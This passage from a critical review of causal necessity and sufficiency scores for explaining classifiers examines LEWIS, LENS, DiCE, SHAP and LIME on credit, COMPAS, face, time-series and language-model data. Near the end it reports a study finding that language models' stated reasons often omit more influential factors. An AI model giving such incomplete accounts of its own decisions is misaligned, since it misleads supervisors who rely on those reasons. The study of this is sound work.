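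Hidden confounding is just as serious. In the earlier example, leaving out age raised the job's necessity from 0.48 to 0.69. That error is far larger than the 5% in the monotonicity test, and a bigger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. Wang and Li did include hidden confounders, since their five hidden features affect both the treatment and the outcome. But they also had experimental results for every group they trained on, which lenders don't have.

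In all these simulations, the people who designed the method also wrote the equations and decided what would count as success. This matters even if they weren't biased, because people naturally test a method on the problems they designed it to solve. The evidence would be stronger if somebody else wrote the equations, kept them secret, and handed over only the records and a diagram that might contain mistakes. The recourse study by Li, Sinnott and colleagues partly did this with its 20 rival diagrams. Anyone with German-syn's equations could run a similar test on LEWIS's scores by reversing one arrow in the diagram at a time and recording how far each score moves from the truth.

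## Comparisons on real data

Real datasets don't include true scores for the attributes, so researchers judge a ranking of attributes by earlier studies, common sense or a proxy, such as how often changing a top-ranked attribute reverses the decision. Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four real datasets and, "in the absence of ground truth", compared its results with intuitions from the literature.

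Agreement with intuition is a weak test of the scores, because it is easy to find an intuition that fits once the result is known. In the German credit data, checking-account status and credit history had near-perfect sufficiency scores, while necessity scores were low. Galhotra and colleagues explain the low necessity by saying that several attributes support a good credit rating, so losing one rarely matters. That is plausible, but if the necessity scores had been high, one could have said just as plausibly that lenders refuse anyone with a serious weakness.

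A somewhat better check is whether separate results fit together. In the LEWIS results, improving the account status was more likely to win approval for older applicants than for younger ones. Wang and colleagues found, in their demonstration on the same data, that good account status was more *necessary* for younger applicants. Both results make sense if older applicants tend to have other strengths, such as a longer credit history. Improving their account status would then be more likely to get them a loan, and worsening it would be less likely to get them rejected.

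### LEWIS on four datasets

| Dataset | Rows | Attributes | What the classifier predicts | Source of the causal diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | A 2019 fairness paper by Chiappa |
| Adult | 48,000 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | The same paper |
| COMPAS | 5,200 | 7 | Reoffending within two years | A 2018 fairness paper by Nabi and Shpitser |
| Drug consumption | 1,886 | 13 | When a person last took magic mushrooms, if ever | Galhotra and colleagues |

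Galhotra and colleagues trained the black box, usually a random forest, on part of each dataset and estimated the scores from its predictions for the rest. They ranked the attributes by LEWIS's joint score and compared the ranking with those from SHAP and permutation importance. They also compared LEWIS with LIME and SHAP on individual cases.

These rankings can differ even if every method works perfectly. LEWIS takes the largest joint score over all pairs of values, however rare. SHAP's global rankings usually average the size of an attribute's contributions over everybody, so an attribute with a rare but beneficial value can rank high in LEWIS and low in SHAP. Suppose that owning a home raises everyone's chance of approval by 20 percentage points and never harms anyone. The joint score is 0.20 however many applicants own homes, but the average size of the marginal Shapley value is 0.10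 if half of them do and 0.036 if 10% do.

### Home ownership in the German data

LEWIS ranked housing higher than SHAP and permutation importance did. Galhotra and colleagues say that owning a home is highly correlated with a positive outcome, but only about 10% of the rows have "own" as the housing value. They argue that shuffling the column therefore doesn't generate new cases, so permutation importance misses the attribute. Their claim about shuffling is too strong even if the 10% figure is right, because shuffling would change whether a row says "own" in about 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

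The 10% figure is itself doubtful. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, lists three housing codes, which mean "rent", "own" and "for free", in that order. In the public file, 179 of the 1,000 rows have the first code, 713 the second and 108 the third. So by UCI's list, about 71% of these people own their homes, and the group that makes up about 10% lives rent-free.

However, the list of codes may be wrong. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, the older version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". R Documentation's *creditdata*, which describes what seem to be the same records, lists the housing levels in the order social, rented and freehold. If the numerical codes follow that order, the third code means ownership, and 10% is about right.

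But then the claim about correlation is wrong, because 59% of the people with the third code were good credit risks, compared with 70% of the whole sample and 74% of those with the second code. Under either reading, home owners aren't both rare and unusually good risks. LEWIS may still be right that housing matters to the forest, but the published reason for its disagreement with SHAP is inconsistent with these figures. The way the two methods treat rare values could explain the disagreement without either being mistaken.

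According to the corrected documentation, single men and women who are not single share a code, so nobody can recover a person's sex from these data. The opening example in the LEWIS paper reports that a better account status is more likely to reverse a refusal for men than for women, but the two groups it compares aren't simply men and women.

LEWIS also assumes that the sample is representative of the population of interest. The German records come from loans that a bank made between 1973 and 1975, with bad loans heavily oversampled. The global scores for these data therefore describe this mixture of borrowers, and could be quite different for everyone who applies for a loan.

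The scores depend on how cautious the lender is, even for the same people. The cost matrix in *credit-g* (Hofmann, 1994) treats accepting a bad customer as five times as costly as turning away a good one. A lender that followed it would approve only applicants whose predicted risk was below one in six. Improving a single attribute would then reverse fewer refusals than if the lender approved anyone with a risk below one half.

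### Age and marital status

On the Adult census dataset, LEWIS and permutation importance ranked occupation, education and marital status highest, while SHAP ranked age higher than they did. Galhotra and colleagues criticize SHAP for this, saying it picked up the correlation of age with marital status and occupation, since older people are more likely to be married and to have better jobs.

It is odd to treat a high rank for age as an error, because age presumably affects both marriage and career. Galhotra and colleagues praise LEWIS for giving age a high score for one person in the same dataset, on the grounds that age has a causal effect on occupation and marital status. If indirect influence should count, the high rank isn't obviously wrong.

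The forest might also use age directly. Changing only the age on each form and rerunning the classifier would show how much its predictions depend directly on age, though this would test SHAP's ranking and not LEWIS's.

Another result comes closer to a prediction. This dataset records household income for married people and contains more married men than married women. Galhotra and colleagues therefore expected age to be necessary for a high income but not sufficient, since getting older doesn't guarantee marriage. LEWIS did give age a high necessity score and a low sufficiency score. This is some evidence that the scores reflect patterns in the data, including those that come from how it was recorded.

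Replacing the forest with XGBoost gave a similar ranking. A neural network instead put employment class at the top, with country and sex also high because both affect employment class in the diagram. A method that gave the same ranking for every model would be describing the dataset rather than the classifier. The neural network's predictions differed from those of the other two models for more than 20% of the test cases, so we should want its ranking to differ too.

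### Criminal records and drug use

Courts use the COMPAS program to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, LEWIS ranked juvenile crime above age, while SHAP and permutation importance did the reverse. Galhotra and colleagues consider LEWIS's order justified because COMPAS scores depend partly on criminal history and signs of juvenile delinquency.

That argument works if the ranking explains COMPAS. But the paper's task for this dataset is to predict reoffending within two years, and its usual black box is a forest trained for the paper, which can rely heavily on age even if COMPAS does not. SHAP and permutation importance also have to run a model on altered records, which outsiders can't do with COMPAS. These two rankings therefore probably describe the forest, in which case what goes into COMPAS would not be evidence against them.

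In a separate analysis, Galhotra and colleagues used the scores that COMPAS itself had produced. An increase in prior crimes or juvenile crimes had a higher sufficiency score for Black defendants than for white ones. They say this confirms the bias in COMPAS.

The difference in scores matters, but it doesn't show that COMPAS treats the same record differently by race. Suppose a program adds one point per prior crime and labels anyone with five or more points as high-risk. If half of the low-risk Black defendants and a quarter of the low-risk white defendants have four points, one more crime has a sufficiency of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.25 for white defendants, even though the rule is the same for both. The unequal starting points could still be unjust, for example if the police arrest one group more readily, but that would be a different problem and need a different remedy.

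On the drug data, the methods largely agreed, with country and age ranked highest. The diagram for this dataset treats country, age, gender and ethnicity as having no causes among the other attributes, so there is nothing to adjust for, and their correlation with the outcome matches their total causal effect. The agreement is therefore reassuring about the calculations but doesn't help in choosing between the methods. Galhotra and colleagues also note that an earlier study found use of the drug was common in certain countries. This supports the ranking, but it would equally support one based only on correlation.

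### Rerunning the code

SIGMOD, the database conference that published the LEWIS paper, also published an independent attempt to reproduce its results. In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, Anadiotis reran the experiments on a different machine with the code and data that Galhotra and colleagues had submitted, which included a separate script for each figure. The only difficulties were outdated Python packages and scripts that wrote their output to the wrong folder, and he didn't need to contact the LEWIS team.

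Anadiotis fully reproduced most of the results. Some numbers differed, but he judged that the differences didn't affect the paper's conclusions. He doesn't specify which numbers differed or by how much.

The rerun is good evidence that the published figures came from the submitted code, but much weaker evidence that the scores are right, because it used the same causal diagrams, the same coding of the German data and the same way of choosing contexts. An error such as a mislabelled housing category would therefore appear in the rerun too. A stronger test would be for another team to write its own code from the formulas, or to apply the method to new data with a causal diagram from someone else.

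### Do top-ranked features reverse decisions?

Mothilal and colleagues estimated necessity and sufficiency with a proxy that only requires running the classifier. For 200 test cases per dataset, they took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. They then used two methods, DiCE and that of Wachter and colleagues, to search for between one and eight altered versions of each case that would reverse the decision. A feature's necessity is the search's success rate when only that feature can change, and its sufficiency is the drop in the success rate when that feature is held fixed.

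On the German credit data, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing features outside the top three succeeded almost every time. Mothilal and colleagues take this to show that looking only at top-ranked features has limited value.

The comparison is lopsided, though, because the programs could change only one of the German data's 20 features in the first test but 17 in the second. Even if the ranking were perfect, 17 minor features could easily achieve more together than one major feature alone. Letting all of the top three change at once is fairer, and it raised the success rate, but not to 100% when the researchers requested more than one form per case. A completely fair test would compare the top three with other sets of three.

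These figures may differ from LEWIS's near-perfect sufficiency scores for account status and credit history because they cover different cases. LEWIS's scores are for refused applicants and the most helpful change of value, while Mothilal and colleagues pooled cases with both decisions. In LEWIS's results, losing one favourable attribute also seldom reversed an approval.

Features that LIME and SHAP ranked higher generally had higher necessity, which partly supports the rankings. The one exception on the three credit and income datasets was LIME's second-ranked feature for Adult, which was usually education.

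One feature dominates the third dataset, which comes from LendingClub. The company gives each loan one of seven grades, based partly on the borrower's credit score. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. When the researchers requested one form per case, changing LIME's top feature almost always reversed the decision. The success rate fell as they requested more forms, partly because they counted only distinct ones, and changing a loan's grade can produce at most six of the eight requested.

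Sufficiency was close to 0 for the top features in the Adult and German data, and below 20% even for the LendingClub grade when DiCE generated the forms. Almost any feature would score low on this measure, because a high score requires something close to a logical guarantee.

### Disagreements that grow with the number of features

Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often each one changed in the altered forms. On Adult and LendingClub, which have eight features each in the version they used, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on average importance. LIME and SHAP agreed less on the German data, where their correlation with the DiCE counts was below 0.25. In 98% of the German cases, DiCE's two most important features were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average.

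A small invented model from the same paper helps to explain such disagreements. It outputs 1 if $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. For a case in which both equal 1, the methods give these scores:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, with the median case as background | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, with the training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
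| Share of DiCE's forms that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |

SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 0, which is a poor guide to what could change the decision, because lowering $x_2$ below 0.5 reverses the output by itself. SHAP gives this score because it compares the case with a median case in which both features are 0.5. Once $x_1$ is 1, an $x_2$ of 0.5 is just enough for an output of 1, so raising it further has no effect. With the whole training set as background, $x_2$ gets a score of 0.28. Mothilal and colleagues used the median in their main experiments because it is faster, and they acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged SHAP.

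DiCE's nearly equal scores aren't ideal either, because changing $x_1$ alone reverses the output for 89% of its possible values, compared with 50% for $x_2$. Counting how often a feature changes doesn't capture this difference. It also raises the scores of features that DiCE changes for variety, which may be why the number of dependants scored so high in the German data.

The disagreements were largest for a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Its 222 features are 200 possible complaints, 13 measures taken at triage and 9 demographic details. The average importance scores from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed the prediction nearly twice as often as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, that third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse, which one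 would expect to matter a lot.

Mothilal and colleagues point out that LIME gives demographic details little weight, so someone who looked only at LIME might think the model is fair, whereas SHAP and DiCE suggest that these details can alter its predictions. An auditor can settle this without choosing between the methods, by changing a patient's recorded race or marital status and rerunning the model to see whether that entry directly affects the prediction.

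### LENS against SHAP, Anchors and DiCE

LENS, which searches for sets of features sufficient for a decision, outperformed three other methods in tests by Watson and colleagues. In the first test, they took 50 cases from a nine-attribute version of the German data. For each set size, they compared SHAP's top-ranked features with the best set LENS could find, scoring both by how often the decision stays the same when everything outside the set varies. LENS scored higher on average, both on these cases and on 25 emails from a spam filter.

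LENS was almost certain to win, because it tries all the sets of a given size and picks the one with the highest sufficiency, which was also the measure of success. With nine attributes, there are only 511 sets to try. The size of the gap is still useful to know, because people often read SHAP's top few features as if they were together enough to produce the decision. The German classifier was also a poor one to explain, because its accuracy was 71%, and calling every borrower a good risk would have been 70% accurate, since 700 of the 1,000 were good risks.

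The second comparison was with Anchors, a later system from the creators of LIME. It returns a rule, such as "savings are low and the loan is long", that should preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability. Watson and colleagues set this probability at 0.9 and ran both systems on 100 German cases. Anchors fell short of 0.9 in 14 cases, while LENS reached it in all 100.

LENS reports only sets that reach the threshold, so its perfect record mainly confirms that the program works. By default, Anchors allows a failure rate of up to 10%. Its 14 failures in 100 are slightly above that, but a true rate of 10% would produce at least that many by chance about one time in eight. Anchors therefore roughly met its guarantee, while LENS has a stricter guarantee that it can meet when there are few enough attributes to search them all.

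They also compared the two on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" together were sufficient for this label, and that replacing any one of the three would reverse it. This helps a developer see how fragile the prediction is. However, the result depends on the replacement word. The classifier labelled the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive, so Watson and colleagues used "plate" instead.

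The third comparison was with DiCE, on 50 people from the Adult data. LENS found lower-cost changes for the vast majority of them, and DiCE found no option that was better than all of LENS's. DiCE's changes cost more partly because DiCE also selects for variety. LENS produces variety by changing different sets of features, but it gives only the lowest-cost change for each set. Someone who can't make that change may prefer to see several ways of changing the same features.

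The features varied independently in all of these tests. Watson and colleagues added one example with a causal model, for a 23-year-old man whom the German classifier had rated a bad risk. Without causal links, his options included getting a highly skilled job and repaying the loan over 30 months instead of 45, but when the links were included, the easiest option was to turn 24.

Waiting a year may still have been unlikely to get him the loan, because Watson and colleagues set the sufficiency threshold to 0 for this example, so an option didn't have to be likely to work. Their causal model also draws new random values for everything that a changed attribute affects. When the man's age changes to 24, the values that depend on age are redrawn and may improve by chance. Pearl's procedure would instead keep his background factors fixed as he aged.

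## Applications to credit ratings, images and other data

Researchers have also computed necessity and sufficiency scores for company ratings, images of faces, signals recorded over time, oil prospects and language models. These are research demonstrations that score past or invented cases rather than people waiting for a decision. The house-valuation model that Urbaniak and colleagues analysed is closer to real use because a company already relies on it, but this doesn't show that the company relies on explanations of the model.

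The applications differ mainly in what the researchers change and what they assume about causes:

| Data | What changes | Causal assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | A company's attributes | A diagram learned partly from the data |
| Faces | Visible traits, such as baldness | Traits don't affect one another |
| Time series | Stretches of a signal | A model of hidden factors learned from the data |
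| Regions | Whether a case falls inside a region | The inputs have no causes |
| Oil and gas prospects | One entry on an assessment | Entries don't affect one another |
| Language models | One field or passage of text | An edit leaves the rest of the text unchanged |

### Learning the diagram for credit ratings

LEWIS needs a causal diagram, which lenders rarely have. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka used algorithms that try to learn the diagram from data. One of them, PC, tests which variables become independent when others are held fixed, but it often can't determine the direction of some arrows. Another, DirectLiNGAM, assumes that effects are linear and that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. Under those assumptions, predicting an effect from its cause leaves errors that are independent of the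 cause, but predicting the cause from the effect leaves errors that depend on the effect. DirectLiNGAM uses this difference to infer which way each arrow points.

They tested the algorithms on simulated data with eight variables and 5,000 rows, repeating each test 100 times. They passed each learned diagram to LEWIS and compared every attribute's highest joint score with the true one. These are the average errors when all effects were linear, with the correlation between the estimated and true rankings in brackets:

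| Source of the diagram | Uniform noise | Bell-curve noise |
|---|---|---|
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.003 (0.99) | 0.361 (0.33) |
| PC, told that the outcome causes nothing | 0.009–0.070 (0.98–0.91) | 0.009–0.101 (0.98–0.90) |
| No diagram | 0.171 (0.61) | 0.191 (0.56) |

With no diagram, LEWIS assumes that nothing confounds the comparison. DirectLiNGAM removed almost all of the resulting error when its assumptions held, but nearly doubled it when the noise followed a bell curve, so a wrong diagram can be worse than none. PC did well with both kinds of noise. Its results are ranges because the researchers filled in the undecided arrows in the ways that gave the best and the worst ranking. An analyst couldn't choose the best way without already knowing the true ranking.

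When the effects were nonlinear and the noise was Gaussian, no method's ranking had a correlation above 0.39 with the true ranking, compared with 0.33 when no diagram was used. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that monotonicity may fail in such data, and a better diagram wouldn't fix that.

They then analysed 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank, a regional bank in Japan. They reduced the bank's ratings to "high" and "low" and trained a random forest to predict them from industry, capital stock, number of employees, annual sales, and total liabilities and equity. The scores therefore describe this forest, not the bank's own rating process. They used DirectLiNGAM to infer the causal arrows among the four numerical attributes, and added arrows themselves from industry to all four and from every attribute to the rating.

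Industry had the highest joint score, while employees and sales mattered less. Takahashi and colleagues explain that changing a company's industry would also change its other attributes, but this partly restates the arrows they had drawn in the diagram. Without a diagram, all the scores were lower, especially the one for capital stock, which they say contradicts domain knowledge. They also found the learned arrows sensible, such as the one from capital stock to total liabilities and equity, though that arrow is partly arithmetic because the total includes capital stock.

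These checks are weak, and the simulations don't help much. When the researchers had DirectLiNGAM assume that every attribute directly affects the outcome, its error with bell-curve noise was 0.1910, compared with 0.1912 with no diagram. They describe using the same assumption for the bank, although they label it as the assumption that the outcome causes nothing. The diagram changed the bank's scores, but we can't tell whether it improved them.

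### Changing a face

An image classifier takes pixels as input, and asking what would have happened if one pixel had been darker is rarely useful. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) changed recognisable traits instead. They studied a black-box classifier that labels faces as attractive or unattractive, and scored six traits: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness. The team included Babak Salimi, one of the creators of LEWIS.

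They used StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic face. A small neural network called a shift predictor takes these numbers and a requested trait, and returns new numbers $\hat z$. They trained it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traits}} + \gamma\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert.$$

The first term is large if a separate classifier doesn't recognise the requested trait in the new face. The second penalises moving far from the original numbers, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. StyleGAN2 then generates the new face, and the black box classifies it. Repeating this for 200 generated faces gives the share of decisions that change.

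Each trait gets separate scores for increasing and decreasing it. For example, baldness has a high necessity score for increases, because making people bald often turns "attractive" into "unattractive". It also has a high sufficiency score for decreases, because giving people more hair often has the opposite effect. LEWIS requires someone to decide in advance which direction is favourable, but separate scores make this unnecessary. Increases in makeup, blond hair and youth had the highest sufficiency scores for an "attractive" label.

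StyleGAN2 may change more of an image than the researchers intended. Suppose a classifier judges attractiveness only by how young a face looks. If StyleGAN2 also makes people look older whenever it makes them bald, baldness will get a high necessity score for increases even though the classifier ignores it.

Alipour and colleagues noticed that other traits changed along with the requested one, which they describe as a sign that the shift predictor produces realistic faces and takes account of related traits. But realistic combinations aren't necessarily causal effects. Bald people in photographs are more often older men, but shaving someone's head doesn't make that person older or male. The method also assumes that the six traits are independent, so changing one should leave the other five unchanged. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the traits' effects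 well, and they propose learning a causal model of the traits.

They checked the scores on a simpler classifier with known weights, a logistic regression that uses only the estimated traits. The scores matched the weights. For instance, maleness, moustache and baldness had negative weights and high necessity scores for increases. This supports the basic method, but unlike a real image classifier, the regression can't respond to anything outside the traits it receives, such as a change in lighting or expression. It would also be useful to measure all six traits again on each edited face and report how far the other five had moved.

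### Removing part of a signal

Ma, Shi and colleagues (*Beyond Sufficiency*, 2026) explain classifiers of time series, such as heart traces, by selecting stretches of the signal. They call a selection sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they replace everything else with random noise, and necessary if the prediction changes when they replace only the selection. The noise has the average and spread typical of each moment in the training data.

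Removing part of an input is a different contrast from giving an attribute another value. For example, the second lender approves an applicant with high savings and a good history. If we change the applicant's savings to "low", the lender always refuses. If we replace them with a random applicant's savings, the lender refuses 45% of the time, because 55% of applicants have high savings. If we leave the savings box blank, the result depends on how the lender treats incomplete forms. If it refuses all of them, every box will look necessary.

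An example from Ma and colleagues shows how much the replacement can matter. A trace that a classifier labels as a heart attack has a raised segment and a related lowered one. They say that keeping either segment alone preserves the label, but that removing only the raised one changes it. Keeping only the lowered segment and removing only the raised one both leave the lowered segment real and replace the raised one with noise. The two tests differ only in whether the rest of the trace is real or noise, so the label can change only because the real remainder counts against a heart attack and the noise doesn't.

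Noise can also produce signals that no heart would generate, so Ma and colleagues use a second method to estimate necessity. Their system, TimePNS, learns a model of hidden factors that drive the signal and affect one another over time. It changes one factor at one moment, keeps the background noise it has inferred for the others, and works out the later consequences, much like Pearl's three steps. It then turns the altered factors back into a signal and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, which helps to refine the selection. Although TimePNS is named after the probability of necessity and sufficiency, it doesn't calculate it directly, because the fall in confidence isn't the probability that the prediction would change.

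On three synthetic datasets where the researchers knew which stretches mattered, TimePNS scored highest on a measure that combines the share of selected points that are correct with the share of correct points found. It scored 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86, compared with 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83 for the best rival on each. TimePNS was more selective than thorough, and on each dataset, at least one rival found more of the correct points.

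Three real datasets have no such answers, so Ma and colleagues removed the selected points and measured how much the predictions worsened. They worsened most when TimePNS chose the points. In one epilepsy recording, removing half the points reduced the classifier's confidence by 0.740 when TimePNS chose them and by 0.001 when an earlier method, TimeX, did. Keeping only the selected points preserved the prediction with either method. TimeX's selection was therefore sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, though this is only one recording.

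### Inside and outside a region

The contrast can also be between whole groups of inputs. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region $A$ of inputs and a range $B$ of outputs such that cases inside $A$ get outputs in $B$ and cases outside $A$ don't. They score the pair by

$$\Pr(f(X) \in B \mid X \in A) \times \Pr(f(X) \notin B \mid X \notin A).$$

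For the second lender, let $B$ be approval. If $A$ contains everyone with high savings, the score is 0.60 × 1 = 0.60, the same as LEWIS's joint score. If $A$ contains everyone with both high savings and a good history, it describes the lender's rule exactly, and the score is 1.

But a meaningless region also gets a positive score. If $A$ contains everyone who owns a mobile phone, and phone ownership is unrelated to anything the lender uses, the score is 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.22. This happens because the two probabilities come from separate random draws, so the score compares different people rather than two versions of the same person. The formula that Chen and colleagues use for training avoids this by taking the selected features from one case and the rest from another, and keeping the rest the same in the versions inside and outside $A$. Phone ownership then scores 0, and high savings still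 score 0.60.

They compared their method with 17 others, including LEWIS, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Regional method | LEWIS |
|---|---|---|
| Edible or poisonous mushrooms | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Serious late payment | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Phishing websites | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| German credit | 0.75 | 0.46 |

This comparison isn't much of a test of LEWIS, which ranks attributes and doesn't produce regions. Chen and colleagues turned its selected attributes into a box around the average values of cases with the desired output, so a poor box would lower the score even if LEWIS had picked the right attributes. Their own method learns its regions by maximising a version of the score. The comparison does show that a list of important attributes can poorly describe when a classifier gives a particular output. On the mushroom data, the box made from LENS's features scored 0.25, no better than a meaningless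 region would score if half of all cases had that output.

Chen and colleagues treat the classifier as the whole causal system and its inputs as having no causes, so they need no causal diagram but can't capture indirect influence. Like DiCE, their method needs the classifier's gradient. The boundary of a region is a quadratic equation, which has 21 coefficients even with five features. An engineer could use this equation to detect changes after retraining, as Chen and colleagues do in one demonstration, but a refused applicant would struggle to learn anything from it.

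### Checking LIME and SHAP on oil prospects

Necessity and sufficiency scores can also test explanations from other methods. Before oil and gas companies drill, experts grade patterns in seismic data that suggest hydrocarbons. In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers to predict from such assessments whether a prospect would succeed. They checked whether the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were also the most necessary and sufficient.

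They adapted the counting measures of Mothilal and colleagues. For necessity, they vary one feature of a case and count how often the prediction changes. For sufficiency, they copy a feature's value from one case into cases with the opposite prediction and count how many switch. This sufficiency count is closer to LEWIS's sufficiency score than the original count was, because it starts from cases with the opposite prediction, as LEWIS's score does. Like the original, it assumes that features don't affect one another.

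Chowdhury and colleagues call an explanation robust if the necessity and sufficiency scores both fall as the features' rank falls. SHAP's rankings met this condition for sufficiency with all four classifiers. For necessity, LIME and SHAP both failed with two of them, a naive Bayes model and a voting classifier, because the second-ranked features were more necessary than the first-ranked. The two failures are probably related, since naive Bayes has five of the seven votes in the voting classifier.

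An explanation can fail the test without being wrong. For each rank, the researchers averaged the features' global scores, although LIME and SHAP had ranked the features for individual prospects. A feature that determines the prediction for one unusual prospect should rank first there even if it rarely matters elsewhere, but ranking it first would make the explanation do worse on the test. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful. The features include an initial and a calibrated chance of success, and an expert who revised the first would presumably revise the second.

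### Do language models name the right reasons?

Text suits this kind of test because anyone can edit one passage, leave the others unchanged, and run the model again. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) uses this to choose worked examples for a prompt, by checking whether adding or removing an example changes the model's answers. Ma and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues that tests whether the steps in a language model's written reasoning are necessary and sufficient for its answer.

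Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested the reasons that language models give for their decisions. In one task, a model used an 18-field profile to match a client with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice. The model also had to rank the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers work at the bank BNY, but the 100 profiles and 100 prompts were synthetic.

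For necessity, they changed one factor and counted how often the decision changed in three trials. In the profiles they replaced the field with the most different valid value, and in the prompts they deleted the passage. For sufficiency, they kept one factor, removed or masked the others, and counted how often the decision stayed the same. This second score resembles LENS's sufficiency more than Pearl's. These are the averages over eight models, four of which were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning:

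| Result | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than a named one | 58% | 26% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than a named one | 58% | 9% |

The stated reasons contain some information, but a supervisor who relied on them would often miss a more influential factor. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because a client profile has 15 unnamed fields, any of which could outscore a named one, while a prompt with three risky passages has no unnamed ones left if the model names all three.

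For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, changing the first-named factor to a contrasting value gave an average necessity of 0.62, and blanking it out gave 0.53. The three named factors came in the same order either way. But when the researchers replaced a risky passage with another of the same type, necessity was about 0.31 for all three ranks, compared with 0.71 for a contrasting replacement of the first-named factor. So a necessity of 0.3 in this task may reflect only sensitivity to wording, especially since a one-point change in the risk rating counts as a different decision.

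GPT-5.4 left out fewer highly sufficient factors when it reasoned more. In the adviser task, the share of answers with such an omission fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% with the most. The order in which it listed its reasons didn't improve as steadily. In the prompt task, the models named jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety rules) more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

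## Studies of people

Galhotra and colleagues say that LEWIS generates "human-understandable" explanations. The evaluation they outline in their introduction uses real and synthetic data but no human participants. A brief search of preprints found no test of LEWIS's scores on people, although it could have missed a study published elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people choose among causes and from surveys that ask people to rate counterfactual explanations.

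### Why unusual events look like causes

A dropped match can't start a forest fire without oxygen, yet people blame the match. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, explain this by how normal each event is. They count an event as abnormal if it is statistically unusual or if it breaks a rule about what ought to happen. They propose that people judge how strongly an event caused an outcome roughly as follows:

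$$\text{Strength} = \Pr(\text{event absent}) \times \text{Necessity} + \Pr(\text{event present}) \times \text{Sufficiency}$$

An event is necessary here if the outcome would not have happened without it, with everything else as it actually was. Its sufficiency is how reliably it would produce the outcome if other circumstances varied. The two probabilities represent how readily people imagine each possibility. People easily imagine the world without an abnormal event, so they mostly check whether it was necessary. When an event is normal, they mostly imagine it happening again in other circumstances, so they check whether it would have been sufficient.

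At the second lender, which approves applicants with high savings and a good credit history, this formula gives an approved applicant's savings a strength of 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.78 and their credit history a strength of 0.73. If 95% of applicants had a good history instead of 60%, the history would become more like the oxygen, and its strength would fall to 0.57 while that of savings would rise to 0.97. LEWIS would still give both a necessity score of 1. The joint score LEWIS gives savings would rise from 0.60 to 0.95, but the one it gives history would stay at 0.55 however common good histories became.

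Refusals work differently because either low savings or a bad history is enough. For an applicant with both, neither fault was necessary and each was fully sufficient, so the formula weights each fault only by how normal it is. It predicts that people will give *less* weight to a rare fault, such as a past bankruptcy, if a common one would have led to the refusal anyway.

Icard and colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments, each with 480 people recruited online. In one story, a motion detector goes off after Billy and Suzy enter a room. The versions differ in whether the detector needs one person or two, and in whether Billy is supposed to be there. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. The second experiment replaced rule-breaking with unlikely events. Icard and colleagues excluded people who got a question about the story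 wrong, which left 426 responses in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The effect size in the last column is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that normality explains after accounting for differences between the stories.

| What made the cause abnormal | What the outcome needed | Rating of normal cause | Rating of abnormal cause | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
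| It broke a rule | Both causes | 3.37 | 5.61 | 0.27 |
| It broke a rule | Either cause | 4.18 | 3.25 | 0.05 |
| It was unlikely | Both causes | 4.58 | 5.58 | 0.08 |
| It was unlikely | Either cause | 4.67 | 3.89 | 0.04 |

The reversal appeared in both experiments, though the effects were small when either cause alone was enough to produce the outcome. Blame does not easily explain the reversal, because people rated the rule-breaker as *less* of a cause. In the first experiment, rule-breaking raised the ratings least in the only story with a good outcome, in which a car starts. This could matter for explaining loan approvals, which are also good outcomes.

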